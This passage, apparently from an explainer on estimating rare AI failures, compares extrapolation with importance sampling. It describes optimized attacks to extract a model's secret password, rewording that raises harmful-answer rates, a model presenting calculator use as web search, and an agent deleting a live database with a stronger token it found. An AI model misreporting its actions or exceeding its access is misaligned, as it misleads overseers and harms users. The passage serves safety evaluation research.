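- In the password game, a language model has to keep a password secret while users try to get it. About one prompt in 300 was an attack that the researchers had optimized by computer. They forecast the worst of 891 prompts from 44, which usually included none of these attacks.
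- In a grid game, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About one layout in 700 had many traps, and the others had none. The researchers forecast the worst of 1,920 layouts from 96.

Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the grid game, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of about 8 and 4.

Ordinary training to lower the risk cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6 in the password game but by a factor of 15 in the grid game, so the new method alone had no advantage there. With a simple correction to the forecasts as well, the new method cut the error in the grid game by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. In the password game, both kinds of training also made the most likely leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so a more accurate forecast is hardly needed.

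A gentler version of the method is more relevant to developers who want a better forecast without changing the model much. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the errors shrank by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts not used in training.

Both main settings are artificial, and the researchers built in a rare kind of task that the small sets would usually miss. The large sets were only about 20 times as large as the small ones, so the results don't show that training makes forecasts accurate for deployments thousands or millions of times larger than the tests. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also tested the models only on new examples of the kinds of tasks used in training. Training on a kind of attack requires examples of it, so the method can't prepare a model for an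 attack nobody has thought of.

Training against a score can also make the score misleading. The password score measured only whether a reply's first token leaked the password, so a model could have learned to leak it later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none. A developer would need a similar check for each new score.

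### Searching for the failures instead

Importance sampling is a way to measure rare failures directly. Testers deliberately use many prompts that are likely to cause a failure, then correct for having chosen them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formula:

failure rate = average of (real probability / test probability) × (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass)

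Suppose one real prompt in a million contains a certain trick, and testers put the trick in 500 of their 1,000 test prompts. The trick is then 500,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so each failure it causes counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 300 of those 500 prompts cause a failure, the estimated failure rate is 300/500,000 divided by 1,000, or 0.6 in a million. Testers using random real prompts would need more than a million runs on average to find one failure.

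Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this approach on school math problems that models almost always get right. They made about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing its names and numbers. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The answer is 24, but the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, set to reason briefly, tended to get it wrong. About 82% of its failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7, and other fractions rarely caused errors. This is a performance precipice in a very easy task, and a test with a few random fractions could easily miss it.

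Kim and colleagues' program starts with random versions of a problem, records which numbers and names appear in the failures, and uses those more often in the next round. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing to measure a failure rate equally well. This could save a lot of money, because random testing takes about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. But the program has to find at least one failure before it can tell which numbers and names to use more often, and the study left out combinations of models and problems where failures were too rare to measure.

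Testers can also search for rare answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make unsafe versions, collected harmful answers from these versions, and calculated how likely the original models were to give the same answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original models directly. These calculations would also give the forecasting method better estimates of p than using the probability of one chosen sentence.

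Small changes in wording can make a large difference. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated p of about one in eight million. Another model reworded the request 25 times without trying to trick Llama, and the riskiest version had a p of 28%, about two million times higher. A test of the original wording would have made Llama look safe.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that when importance sampling is applied to the rarest failures, the search over prompts often finds no example, so the estimated rate is zero. Correcting the estimate also requires knowing how often each test prompt would occur in real use. That is easy when a program fills in the numbers in a math problem, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular sentence.

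Testers can find rarer failures by searching in stages. If a tenth of the prompts that reach each stage get past it, six stages lead to a one-in-a-million failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to find prompts that made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long answers. They needed as few as 200 prompts and no access to the models' inner workings. But they built the prompts from random combinations of tokens, and they say their probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior happens in real use.

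Searching for failures can also be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because importance sampling works by causing many failures. A wrong sum or an offensive word in a private test does little harm, but an agent that can send money or delete files could do much more. Testers would have to run such an agent on simulated accounts, where it may behave differently.

A developer can use both methods. Importance sampling gives a better estimate when testers know roughly what a failure looks like and can produce examples. Extrapolation can be used before any failure has been observed, but it depends on near misses as warning signs.

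### Failures with no near misses

Extrapolation works best when risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next. Prompts just before a sharp precipice may look as safe as any others. Someone who tested the juggling problem with every fraction except 2/7 might see very little sign of trouble, and extrapolating from those scores would greatly underestimate the risk.

Some failures that are impossible in a test can happen in use. If PocketOS had tested its agent without a token that could delete live data, the probability p of the agent deleting the live database would have been zero, and the score −log(−log p) would have been minus infinity. No line fitted to such scores could predict what the agent would do after finding a more powerful token.

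Searching for failures can sometimes find ones that extrapolation can't, such as a weakness in the Go program KataGo. The program that found this weakness could try any legal move, but testers of a chatbot or an agent can't try every kind of request, file and tool it might encounter.

New abilities cause a similar problem, because a more capable model may do things its predecessor never did. GPT-5.1, for example, developed a habit OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator but presenting this as a search. Replaying old conversations with GPT-5.1 in place of the older model would have revealed the habit before release, but this method wouldn't reveal failures on requests that users start making only once a model can handle them.

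Even a known behavior can be hard to forecast if test conditions differ from real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. The error could be measured because the behavior was common enough to count directly, but a forecast of a much rarer behavior could be further off without anyone noticing.

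Users also change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where real prompts come from a different source than the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough uses, two sources that are almost identical by standard statistical measures can still have very different worst prompts. In the password game, drawing the small sets only from the mildest kind of attack raised the original model's squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch removed most of this increase, but only because the researchers already had examples of the stronger attacks.

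A high forecast is therefore more informative than a low one. If the line predicts that the worst of a million prompts will cause a failure half the time, the developer has a good reason to delay the release, even though the forecast may be wrong. A forecast of one in a billion is reassuring only for the kinds of prompts in the evaluation set.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real prompts. In the worked example, the worst of the first 10,000 prompts should have a p of about one in 10,000. If the company finds one with a p of 5%, the line is probably wrong, and the company can restrict the model before it reaches a million uses. This only works if the company measures p for the prompts it receives, because the model may well have refused the 5% prompt when the user sent it.
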